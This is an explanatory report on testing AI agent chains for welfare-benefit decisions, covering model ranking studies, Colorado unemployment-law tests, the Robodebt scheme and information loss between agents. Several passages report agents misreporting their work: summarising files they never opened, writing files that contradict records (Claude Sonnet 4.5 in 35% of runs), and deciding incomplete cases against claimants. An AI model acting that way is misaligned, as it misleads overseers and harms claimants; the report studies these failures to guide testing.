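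Language models are unreliable at ranking hundreds of people at once, so the researchers showed the model two households' questionnaire answers at a time and asked which should get the scarcer, more intensive housing. They sampled about 40% of all possible pairs, or roughly 21,000 comparisons for the single adults. A method called Rank Centrality turned these into a ranking by using a random walk between households that tends to step from the loser of a comparison to the winner. Households rank higher the more time the walk spends at them in the long run, so a win over a household that often wins counts for more. The method is closely related to a simple model in which each household i has a strength θᵢ and wins against household j with probability θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

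The researchers ran the whole procedure twice for each model. They compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Group | Two runs of Llama | Two runs of DeepSeek | Models' rankings against official scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.16 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
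| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.07 |

For young people, DeepSeek's second ranking was almost unrelated to its first. The random choice of pairs probably explains little of this, because even in the smallest group each household was compared with about 130 others per run. The answers that most influenced a ranking also changed between runs, and some of them were blanks where the household had not answered the question.

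The researchers then checked how well each ranking picked out the households that received intensive housing. On their measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT reached 0.69 and Llama's rankings about 0.62. For families and young people, neither the official scores nor the models got above 0.57. Both the models and the official scores predicted caseworkers' decisions badly, partly because a household's chances depend on what housing is free at the time.

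These results are strong evidence against using those two models for ranking, but much weaker evidence about current ones. The researchers ran the ranking test only on Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both small and from 2024, to keep confidential records on their own machines. Eight other models, including GPT-4, did an easier task with ten published pairs of households. They mostly gave the same answer each time they saw a pair, but from one pair to the next they switched between favouring the household at greater risk and the one more likely to do well, much as lay volunteers had in an earlier experiment. So some of the instability in the ranking test may come from the size of the models or the length of the questionnaires. An agency that can't send claimants' files to an outside company may also be limited to small models, although it can now choose better ones.

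### How far consistency can be trusted

Run-to-run consistency is useful because an agency can measure it without knowing the correct decision. The agency can send the same file through the chain many times and count how often it gets each decision. If the decisions differ, some claimants' results depend on luck.

Keeping the software's settings the same doesn't remove the variation. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a model to pick out the legal issues in 50 court judgments, then repeated the run with the same model version, instructions and random seed. Agreement between the two runs was 78% on a measure that penalises both missing and extra issues, about the same as the model's agreement with a human expert.

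A consistent agent can give the same wrong answer every time. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. Ten reruns of each of the seven failures produced no correct answers. Every error in that first round of tests went against someone who qualified. By April most of the failures had disappeared, although the model's name was the same.

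Simpson and colleagues write for Aethis, a company that offers a rule engine as the alternative, and they designed the cases to expose this weakness. Their point about unannounced changes still matters, because an agency that tested in March would have had an out-of-date result by April, and the next change could be for the worse.

### What agents do with an open instruction

Most of these tests ask a model a definite question, but the evidence agent in the care worker's claim has to work out for itself what a file needs. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) studied that situation in four invented public-service offices: a city running a participatory budget, a hospital planning ward cover, a college assembling its course catalogue and a municipality monitoring its waterways. Each office was a folder of records with unfinished work, such as a review awaiting a decision or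 a shortfall that shows up only when someone compares two files. Only the agent changed anything in the folder, so the researchers could attribute whatever happened to the agent.

Ten models worked in each office under four instructions, 15 times per combination, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps each. Three instructions were open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The fourth was to write a short text file summarising the files in the folder.

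Under the open instructions, agents read the office's records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. With the explicit task, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half, so many summarised files they hadn't opened. The instruction was a little ambiguous, since a list of the folder's contents might pass for a summary, but staff in a busy agency will write ambiguous instructions too.

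Some of the inaction came from the set-up. The agents could not ask anyone questions, and in 32.4% of open runs they wrote that they needed an instruction. In casework, stopping to ask is often right, but here it counted as producing nothing.

A further 600 runs used the instruction most like casework, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models behaved much as they had before, mentioning at least one pending issue in 59% of runs and working on one in 3.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a pending issue in 87% of its 60 runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. No other model contradicted the records under this instruction, partly because seven of the nine wrote little or nothing that anyone could check. In a chain of agents, a false statement may do more harm than inaction, because the eligibility agent could treat it as established fact.

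The researchers also reworded the open instructions for two of the models. Each model kept its general pattern, but the rates varied widely. In the college office, 60% of one model's runs under the original wording included a statement that it needed an instruction, compared with none under one rewording and all under another.

The contents of the folder mattered too. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their results with runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder. The models that produced most there also tended to produce most in the four offices (a rank correlation of 0.79), but results from the nearly empty folder predicted poorly which models would read the records (0.19). An agency should therefore test agents on files like its own. This need not be expensive, since testing one of these models in one office cost about $3 and took about two hours.

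Kozachek and Srivastava's university used the results to choose an assistant for admissions advice. It picked Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models, because none of the files that model wrote contradicted the records or was empty boilerplate. The university didn't rely on quality ratings. Practitioners who rated some of the runs hadn't agreed well on how much substance a document had, whereas anyone can check a budget figure against the file.

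None of the four offices handled welfare claims, and none of the models were frontier models in 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would do with the care worker's file. The method would still work for testing one.

### Later tests on benefit and legal decisions

The test closest to the care worker's claim uses unemployment law in Colorado. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions with the help of the state's labour department and withheld one or more crucial facts from 56% of them. The right response to an incomplete case was to call it inconclusive. All the models had the statutes and the official guidance for adjudicators, but GPT 5.2 called only 30% of the incomplete cases inconclusive, Gemini 3 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 8%. Sonnet declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none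 contained a disqualifying fact.

Afane and colleagues then told the models not to assume unstated facts. GPT 5.2 now handled 90% of the incomplete cases correctly, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68% because it more often withheld a decision when it had enough information to make one. An agency that tested only incomplete cases would have missed this drop.

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the direction of models' errors as well as their number. For each of 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments. One gave the court's actual decision, another applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the third argued from the story of the case on grounds the law didn't support. The researchers then checked which judgment each model's outcome was closest to.

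GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's decision in 94% of the 128 test cases. Seven of its eight misses were too rigid. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, missed in 45% of cases, and about two thirds of those misses relied on unsupported grounds. Eight misses are too few to show a tendency in one model, but all four commercial models tested leaned towards rigidity. The test covers only criminal law and treats the court's decision as correct, so it has all the drawbacks of using past decisions as a yardstick. Still, if capable agents lean the same way in benefits work, their typical mistake would be to treat the care worker as someone who simply quit.

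### A test plan for the care worker's claim

The agency could begin by giving the invented file to five experienced adjudicators, who decide it separately. They then work together to write down which decisions they would accept, which facts a good decision has to mention and what evidence they would want to see. They also write two bad decisions, as in JusticeAxis. One refuses the claimant because she resigned. The other pays her out of sympathy, with no finding on whether she ever raised the problem with her employer.

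The agency then makes several versions of the file and runs each one many times.

| Version of the file | What a good agent does |
| --- | --- |
| The original, unchanged | Reaches the same acceptable result nearly every time |
| Her account in plainer or clumsier English, or with the documents in another order | Reaches the same result as with the original |
| A different name, with and without an old overpayment on her record | Reaches the same result for every name |
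| No text messages in the file | Asks for them before deciding |
| Texts that first mention staffing a week after she resigned | Treats her case as weaker and gives that reason |
| Wage records, texts and rota all present and consistent | Decides without asking for more |
| Texts lost because she had to return a work phone | Looks for other evidence or escalates |
| Two care homes with one owner, where she complained at one and resigned from the other | Escalates, or explains why the complaint counts |

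The overpayment serves the same purpose as the earlier sanction in the Florida survey. The last two versions are deliberately unusual. The adjudicators should write more of these, based on odd cases they remember, because a designer working from the policy manual will tend to think of cases the manual already covers.

Twenty runs of each version are enough to reveal an unstable agent but too few to show that an agent is reliable. An agent that goes wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 runs (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The agency should do 59 runs at least for the versions in which a mistake would leave her without income.

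For each run, someone checks the result against the panel's list and every fact in the agent's reasons against the file. They also note what the agent asked for and whether it escalated. The agency should decide beforehand which mistakes rule an agent out, because a few serious ones may go unnoticed in a good average. It should test each agent separately and then the whole chain, since mistakes can build up from one handoff to the next.

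Whoever writes the agents' instructions shouldn't see all the test files, because they could tune the instructions to those cases. The agency also has to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, and at regular intervals in case the vendor changes it without saying so.

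## Gathering the facts of a case: Robodebt and the Colorado trial

Whoever writes a test file decides what it contains, but the file on a real claim usually starts with two short accounts of why a job ended, and someone has to decide what else to find out. In the five-agent chain, the evidence agent does most of that work.

An adjudicator decides whether the file is complete and, if it isn't, whom to ask and what to ask them. Any of these choices can settle the claim. If the adjudicator treats the care worker's file as complete, the evidence includes a resignation message that fits the employer's explanation of "personal reasons". If the adjudicator asks the care worker why she resigned, she will probably give the same answer as before. If the adjudicator asks whom she told about the staffing, when and how, she will probably mention the text messages.

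Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, watched adjudicators gather facts in Colorado. In one of their examples, a claimant mentions staffing and safety in passing, and the adjudicator has to find out whether the concern meets the legal test. Many adjudicators kept private "question banks", for instance in a spreadsheet, and copied questions from them to edit for each claim. Newer staff found it hard to write questions that brought out the information they needed. An agency listing how its caseworkers use discretion should ask to see these question banks, because they show what experienced staff have learned to ask.

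Colorado tried to help adjudicators ask better questions. Australia had earlier tried to do without most of the asking.

### How Australia stopped checking with employers

Robodebt was an automated scheme that Australia's government used from 2015 to 2019 to claim back welfare payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview of the inquiry's report, which describes how officials did this work before the scheme.

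Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on the amount. Employers separately report each worker's pay to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of figures for years, and it treated a mismatch as a reason to open a file. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the person. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply more precise pay records. The department did not claim a debt until this review was finished.

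In 2015 the government approved a plan to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken more than 40 years at the old pace. The plan was the main part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The savings depended on removing compliance officers from most cases.

Under the new process, software compared the figures and the department wrote to the person, who had to go online and explain any difference. If she didn't reply, or couldn't explain it to the department's satisfaction, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as her income. If she had received more benefit than that income allowed, the department claimed the difference plus a 10% penalty. It could deduct the money from her current benefit, send debt collectors or take her tax refund.

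Officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant hundreds of thousands of debts. But a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean an overpayment, and staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each of those years. The Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably found most of the money.

### The averaging error worked through

A simplified example shows how averaging creates a debt. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. Her job ends, and she spends the second half on benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

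| | Fortnights 1 to 13 | Fortnights 14 to 26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her situation | In work | On benefit |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct cut in benefit | Not on benefit | A$0 |
| Cut in benefit after averaging | Not on benefit | A$425 |

She earned A$26,000 over the year, which averages A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. That is A$850 above the threshold and would reduce her benefit by A$425. The software calculates an overpayment of A$425 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,525 in all. With the penalty, the department demands A$6,077.50, though she owes nothing.

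In general, if benefit falls by a share *r* of income above a threshold *T*, averaging produces this alleged overpayment for a fortnight in which the person earned *y*:

*r* × [max(0, *ȳ* − *T*) − max(0, *y* − *T*)]

Here *ȳ* is her average income. If she earns the same every fortnight, *y* equals *ȳ* and the alleged overpayment is zero. It is positive in any fortnight when she earns less than her average, provided the average is above the threshold. People tend to claim benefit when their earnings drop, so the errors were mostly to their disadvantage. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unlikely to suit students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

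The result also depended on how the employer had filled in a form. If the woman's employer had told the tax office that she worked only in the first half of the year, the software would have spread her pay over those 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year. A compliance officer could have phoned the employer to find out the real dates.

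### The burden of proof

Before Robodebt, the department had to gather evidence that a debt existed, but under the scheme the recipient had to produce evidence that it didn't, sometimes about earnings from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some people didn't want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. The staff who designed the letters left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online.

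This made the rule for people who didn't respond the scheme's most important rule. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people got in touch, so officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, the department had claimed averaged debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Some of those people had replied to the letter, which asked them to confirm their employer's name and their total pay. They confirmed both because both were right, but nobody had warned them that the department's software would then average the total over the employer's dates.

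Deanna Amato's case shows how little a human official could add once the instructions had settled what counted as evidence. Her lawyer sets out the facts in *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019). Amato had received A$2,882.20 in study benefits in 2012. In 2017 the department wrote to an address she had left about three years earlier, and its second letter came back marked "return to sender". A compliance officer phoned twice and left messages asking her to call back. The officer then recorded, "Because customer failed to answer both attempts, match data will be applied".

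The department claimed a debt of A$2,924.28, which was more than it had paid her, because the calculation included a fortnight for which she had received nothing. It added a penalty and took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. She found out nearly five months later. The department used its legal powers to get records from her employer and bank only after she sued. It had overpaid her by A$1.48 but underpaid her for other fortnights, so on balance it owed her A$485.16.

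The officers on her case followed a detailed script. Under it, they could not treat the income a person had reported as "suitable information" unless the department had already verified it, but they could use the averaged figure. The script had no step for asking a café about a worker's hours, even if an officer suspected that they had varied. An AI agent with the same instructions would probably make the same mistake faster.

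### Legal advice and tribunal rulings

The government had early warning that averaging was unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law because the law required actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers were briefed that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the draft proposal for cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. The draft didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

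Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, sponsored the proposal. The Royal Commission found that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he didn't ask why the legal position had reversed. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, quotes the finding at length.

By January 2017 the press was reporting many plainly wrong debts. The Department of Social Services then obtained a new in-house opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", which cited no statute or court decision. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked about the 2014 advice, officials said the process had since changed to let people correct the figures, though that option had been in the plan from the start. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 accepted that the debts were accurate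 on the information available, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent the department a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

Meanwhile, people were challenging their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could decide a case afresh. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024) reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first level questioned averaging as evidence of income or debt in 431 decisions. It accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case in about 114 others. Almost four in five of these decisions therefore questioned the method.

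Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the earliest rulings in March 2017. He had asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply skipped two of the questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. The department's lawyers decided there were no grounds for an appeal.

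If the department thought Carney was wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, which usually published its decisions; otherwise it should have stopped averaging. Instead it did what the tribunal required in each case, such as collecting other evidence, and went on averaging for everyone else. It justified this on the grounds that not every tribunal member rejected the method. In May 2018, an internal recommendation against appealing included a warning that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

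The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people who challenged their debts later usually had no way to know that others had won. The department also shared the rulings poorly among its own staff. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The Royal Commission also found that staff had not told the department's head about the adverse decisions, although the law required the head to take relevant ones into account. Kyrou described a bill that would require a replacement tribunal to publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law.

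A federal judge later concluded that the government could have avoided the hardship by following the rulings or by appealing them so that a court could settle the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the judge's conclusion as a lesson for other agencies.

### The court concession and the settlements

Two women took the question to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the government's lawyers warned that averaging could not establish a debt for someone whose income varied. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge ruled. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, wrote that averaged tax data "cannot, without more, support a conclusion" that someone had been overpaid (The Mandarin, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission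 final report*).

In the second case, Amato's, the government conceded in November 2019 that the averaged debt, the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were all unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. On 19 November the responsible minister announced that the government would no longer claim debts based on averaged tax data alone. Other recipients filed a class action the same day.

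In 2020 the government promised to cancel the averaged debts and refund what people had paid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A settlement approved in June 2021 added A$112 million, including legal costs. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

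The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two members of the class sought to appeal against the settlement. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government negotiated a second settlement, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026.

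The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the refunds and the first settlement. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, and the rest covers legal costs and running the scheme. People from whom the department recovered money on an averaged debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Others with averaged debts can take A$1,000 if they show a loss. Anyone in either group can ask for an individual assessment instead, which may bring more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach notes many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

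Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered. The Department of Social Services writes in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* that the first payments are expected by the end of 2026. The court heard that the fixed payments should be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028. Some people will therefore get their compensation more than a decade after the department wrote to them.

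### Drafting questions in Colorado

Colorado's labour department kept its adjudicators and gave them a tool to help with their questions. Magesh and colleagues built it with the department and the US Department of Labor, using two language models. One reads the accounts from the claimant and the employer and suggests topics to follow up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift." The adjudicator picks from these and can add instructions. The other model then drafts questions, which she can edit, delete or add to. She still decides whether to send any questions, and whether they go to the claimant, the employer or both.

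The researchers trained the drafting model on 46,000 examples from claims that the department's most experienced adjudicators had handled. Claimants' records had to stay on the department's own systems, so both models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the best commercial models.

Eight adjudicators tried the tool on 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each worked with the tool one week and without it the next, and each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without it. They produced 788 of the planned 800 drafts because one adjudicator was promoted partway through. Six reviewers from the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing where either came from, and chose the one they would rather send to a real person.

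The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.8). Adjudicators finished some easy claims faster but lost that time editing the model's questions on complicated ones. The drafts became slightly longer, from 3.8 questions to 4.3. In 750 comparisons, the reviewers had no reliable preference between drafts written with and without the tool. Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, so an agency that relied on a staff survey would have concluded that the tool worked.

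The result was different when the reviewers compared the model's unedited drafts with the questions adjudicators had sent when the claims were live. They preferred the model's drafts in 54% of the 90 comparisons, preferred the original questions in 31%, and rated the rest equal. The sample is small, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the reviewers had no real preference (p = 0.1). If the model was better than past practice, it is odd that it didn't help the people who used it.

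Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations. The eight adjudicators, whom managers had helped select, may have been better than average. The trial may have given them better working conditions, with no backlog and all the information on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (a Hawthorne effect). The trial can't separate these explanations, but any of them could explain why reviewers preferred the adjudicators' drafts to the originals, by 56% to 26%, when the same adjudicators worked without the tool. So an agency might improve its questions as much by giving adjudicators more time as by giving them a model.

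Magesh and colleagues also conclude that the model alone performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, which seems too generous. In their own comparisons, the reviewers favoured unaided adjudicators over the model alone and strongly preferred drafts that an adjudicator had edited to the model's unedited ones. The model's questions were probably better than a busy office's but worse than a careful adjudicator's. An evidence agent in a chain would send its own questions with nobody to edit them, although a newer or larger model might draft better ones.

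Adjudicators left the model's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and replaced almost all of it 1% of the time, so the trial shows little sign of automation bias. They might edit less if they had a backlog.

The most encouraging result is that the tool closed a gap between adjudicators. Two of them said it often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed. With it, they asked roughly one more question per claim, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts. Reviewers had favoured their colleagues' drafts when the two worked without the tool, but not when they used it. However, this finding rests on only two people, whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers. Sharing a tool could also lead adjudicators to miss the same topics, if none of them asks about what the model never suggests.

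The claims were old, so no claimant or employer answered any of these questions. The trial therefore can't show whether better questions lead to more accurate decisions or fewer rounds of letters.

### When evidence is missing or in conflict

Australia's compliance officers and the Robodebt software both compared tax records with reported income. When the two didn't match, the officers asked questions, but the scheme treated the mismatch as proof of a debt. Like the officers, an evidence agent can use an estimate to decide what to ask, but it must not pass the estimate on as a fact.

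An agent could easily make this mistake with the care worker's irregular pay. If one month's wage record is missing, a language model can fill the gap with the average of the other months. That figure would look like any other in a summary, so the eligibility agent would have no reason to check it. The file should therefore give each figure's source, the dates it covers, and whether somebody reported it or the agent calculated it.

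An agent that finds an empty field should also find out why it is empty. Perhaps nobody asked, the question never arrived, the person received it and didn't reply, or she replied that no such document exists. The department had good reason to think that Amato had never seen its letters, because one had come back, but it used the same process for her as for someone who had refused to answer. An agent should instead try another way of reaching the person, and then ask whoever can most easily supply the record. For pay records that is usually the employer, and the agency often has legal powers to demand them that a former employee lacks.

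When two sources conflict, the agent should first check whether they describe the same thing. An annual total and a set of fortnightly reports can both be correct. The entry "resigned, personal reasons" and the care worker's account of unsafe nights can also both be correct, if a payroll clerk wrote the entry after reading only her resignation message. The agent should put each side's specific claim to the other and explain how it will use the answer. It should ask the employer whether she raised concerns about staffing and what the rota shows, because "Please confirm the reason for leaving" will only get the same answer again.

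If the facts are still uncertain after all this, the burden of proof decides who loses. Who bears that burden is a legal question that depends on what the agency is trying to do. An agency that wants money back generally has to establish that the person owes it. Brumby-Rendell argued that Robodebt had reversed this burden without authority from parliament. For a new claim, the applicant usually has to show that she qualifies, and in most US states a worker who quit has to show good cause. The care worker could therefore lose if nobody can establish that she complained. But the burden of proof matters only once the agency has made a reasonable effort to find out, so an agent still has to ask.

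A designer can shift the burden without noticing, through a 14-day deadline, an upload page that accepts only payslips, or a rule that closes the case when nobody replies. A lawyer should approve each of these defaults, and the agency should count how many cases each one decides. If a default meant for rare cases decides most cases, as averaging did, it has become the agency's real policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme also recommended that staff not pursue a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to. This at least limits the harm from a wrong default.

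The evidence agent also needs a way to report that it could not establish a fact. When Afane and colleagues tested models on Colorado unemployment law, the models often decided incomplete cases anyway, and one of them usually decided against the claimant. The agent should therefore mark unresolved questions as open and list whom it asked, when, and what came back. The eligibility agent can then apply the burden of proof and give that as its reason, so that the care worker can see what she would need to prove.

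Suppose she hasn't yet sent her texts and the employer hasn't replied. The file should record that she reports complaining three times, the date the agent asked for her texts, and that the employer has not answered a question about night staffing. It should not record that there is no evidence she complained.

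## Passing a case from one agent to the next

A careful record of what the care worker reports, and of what is still unconfirmed, helps her only if it reaches the eligibility agent intact. A human adjudicator who phones a claimant may write a poor note but still remember what she heard when she decides the claim. The eligibility agent has only the note and any documents the designer lets it open.

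Suppose the care worker types this into the intake chat: "It was two of us on nights for the whole home. I told my manager, then I texted her twice, and nothing changed. I couldn't go on like that." If the evidence agent is careless, her claim could go like this.

| Agent | What it passes on | What has dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | "Resigned owing to stress about night staffing. Says she told her manager." | The texts, and so the hint that written proof exists |
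| Evidence | "Resigned, personal reasons (stress). No supporting documents." | Her complaint, and the fact that "personal reasons" was the employer's phrase |
| Eligibility | "Left for personal reasons. Good cause not shown." | Any sign that the reason is in dispute |
| Checking | "Approved. The reasons support the decision." | Nothing more, but it compared the reasons only with the summary |
| Decision letter | "You left your job for personal reasons." | Her own account |

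No agent in the table invents much. The intake agent left out the texts because nobody yet knew that the employer would give a different reason. It also interpreted her last sentence as "stress", and the evidence agent copied the word as a fact. Because "stress" fitted "personal reasons" fairly well, the evidence agent combined the two. This left the eligibility agent with no dispute to notice, and the agent that writes to her has not seen anything she wrote.

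*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) evaluated a similar arrangement, in which software interviewed a person, extracted a structured record and answered other people's questions from it. Each transition lost or distorted information. The system replaced specific details with abstractions and turned conversational answers into formal academic language. The record's format didn't properly separate what the person had stated from what the system had inferred, so the system presented both with equal confidence.

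Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that tidy formats make this worse. An entry such as "reason for leaving: personal" looks the same whether the agent was certain or nearly chose something else. Informal accounts may be at the greatest risk. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) examined entries that AI systems had written to memory and found that 55% of those drawn from conversational hearsay no longer showed who said it or how sure they were, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. If benefits work is similar, a claimant's chat will lose more of this information than an employer's form.

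The software around a model can lose information however well the model summarises. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) identifies five points at which this software determines what survives, including a cap on how much of a tool's output the model reads and another on how much history it keeps. If the software cuts long chats at a fixed length and a claimant mentions her texts at the end, the model won't see that she mentioned them.

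### The error arithmetic

Suppose each of five steps independently introduces an error into 2% of files. About 90.4% of files (0.98⁵) will then have no errors, and about 9,600 of every 100,000 will have at least one. An agency whose vendor promised 98% accuracy may not expect that many.

The agency could add an agent that checks the finished file. If it catches 70% of the faulty files, about 2,900 remain. If it tends to miss the same errors as the other agents and catches only 20%, about 7,700 remain. The agency would then have to cut the error rate at every step from 2% to about 0.7% to reach 2,900 without a better checker.

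When every agent runs on the same model, their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all five agents go wrong on the same files, only 2,000 files contain an error, compared with 9,600 if the errors were independent. But a checker running on the same model will probably go wrong on those files too, and the errors will keep falling on the same sort of claimant. An agency that looks only at the total could mistake the lower number for an improvement.

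Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how similarly agents running on the same model can behave. In one experiment, 30 such agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. The researchers conclude that when one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too.

Using a different model for the checker should help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they share a developer or an architecture, but also if both are generally accurate. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%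 of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time. An agency can test its own checker by planting known errors in test files and counting how many the checker finds.

An early error does the most damage when it stops a later agent from asking a question it would otherwise have asked. A misspelt job title changes nothing, and a wage figure that is $40 out matters only if the claimant is close to the earnings threshold. "Personal reasons" is decisive because it leaves later agents no reason to look further. If the intake agent had instead recorded five complaints when there were three, the mistake would probably have come out when the texts arrived.

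### Experiments on chains of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) is an early catalogue of what goes wrong when agents work together. It covers more than 1,600 records of runs from seven systems and sorts the failures into 14 kinds. Flaws in a system's design accounted for 44.2% of failures, breakdowns between agents for 32.3% and inadequate checking for 23.5%. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but they ran on models of GPT-4's generation, so those rates are out of date.

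The categories have lasted better. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used them to explain a chain of agents that produced a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer taxonomy that covers only communication failures. It is based on groups of agents that deliberated over several rounds and reached a wrong answer, so it fits a one-way chain less well.

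More recent experiments measure how much a handoff loses. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, put six models into 56 small puzzle worlds whose rules they had to discover by trial and error. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each and left the next agent a note of up to 300 characters. A note of that length could hold all the rules of a world, and agents given a note with all the rules nearly always did well. Yet for most of the models, the chain of agents got only about as far in eight rounds as the single agent did in four.

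Liu then varied what the writer of each note could read. A fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as the agent that had played all the rounds, so changing agents did not itself cause the loss. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. When the writer could also read the record of every earlier round, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the worlds where these models had lost most. Telling the writer to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open hardly helped. For the same two models, a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time.

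Liu doesn't say that losses of this size would occur in real work, and in a benefits claim, unlike in a puzzle, people state most of the facts outright. But the intake agent has the same difficulty as Liu's early players. It can't tell the next agent that the texts matter, because they start to matter only when the employer's form arrives.

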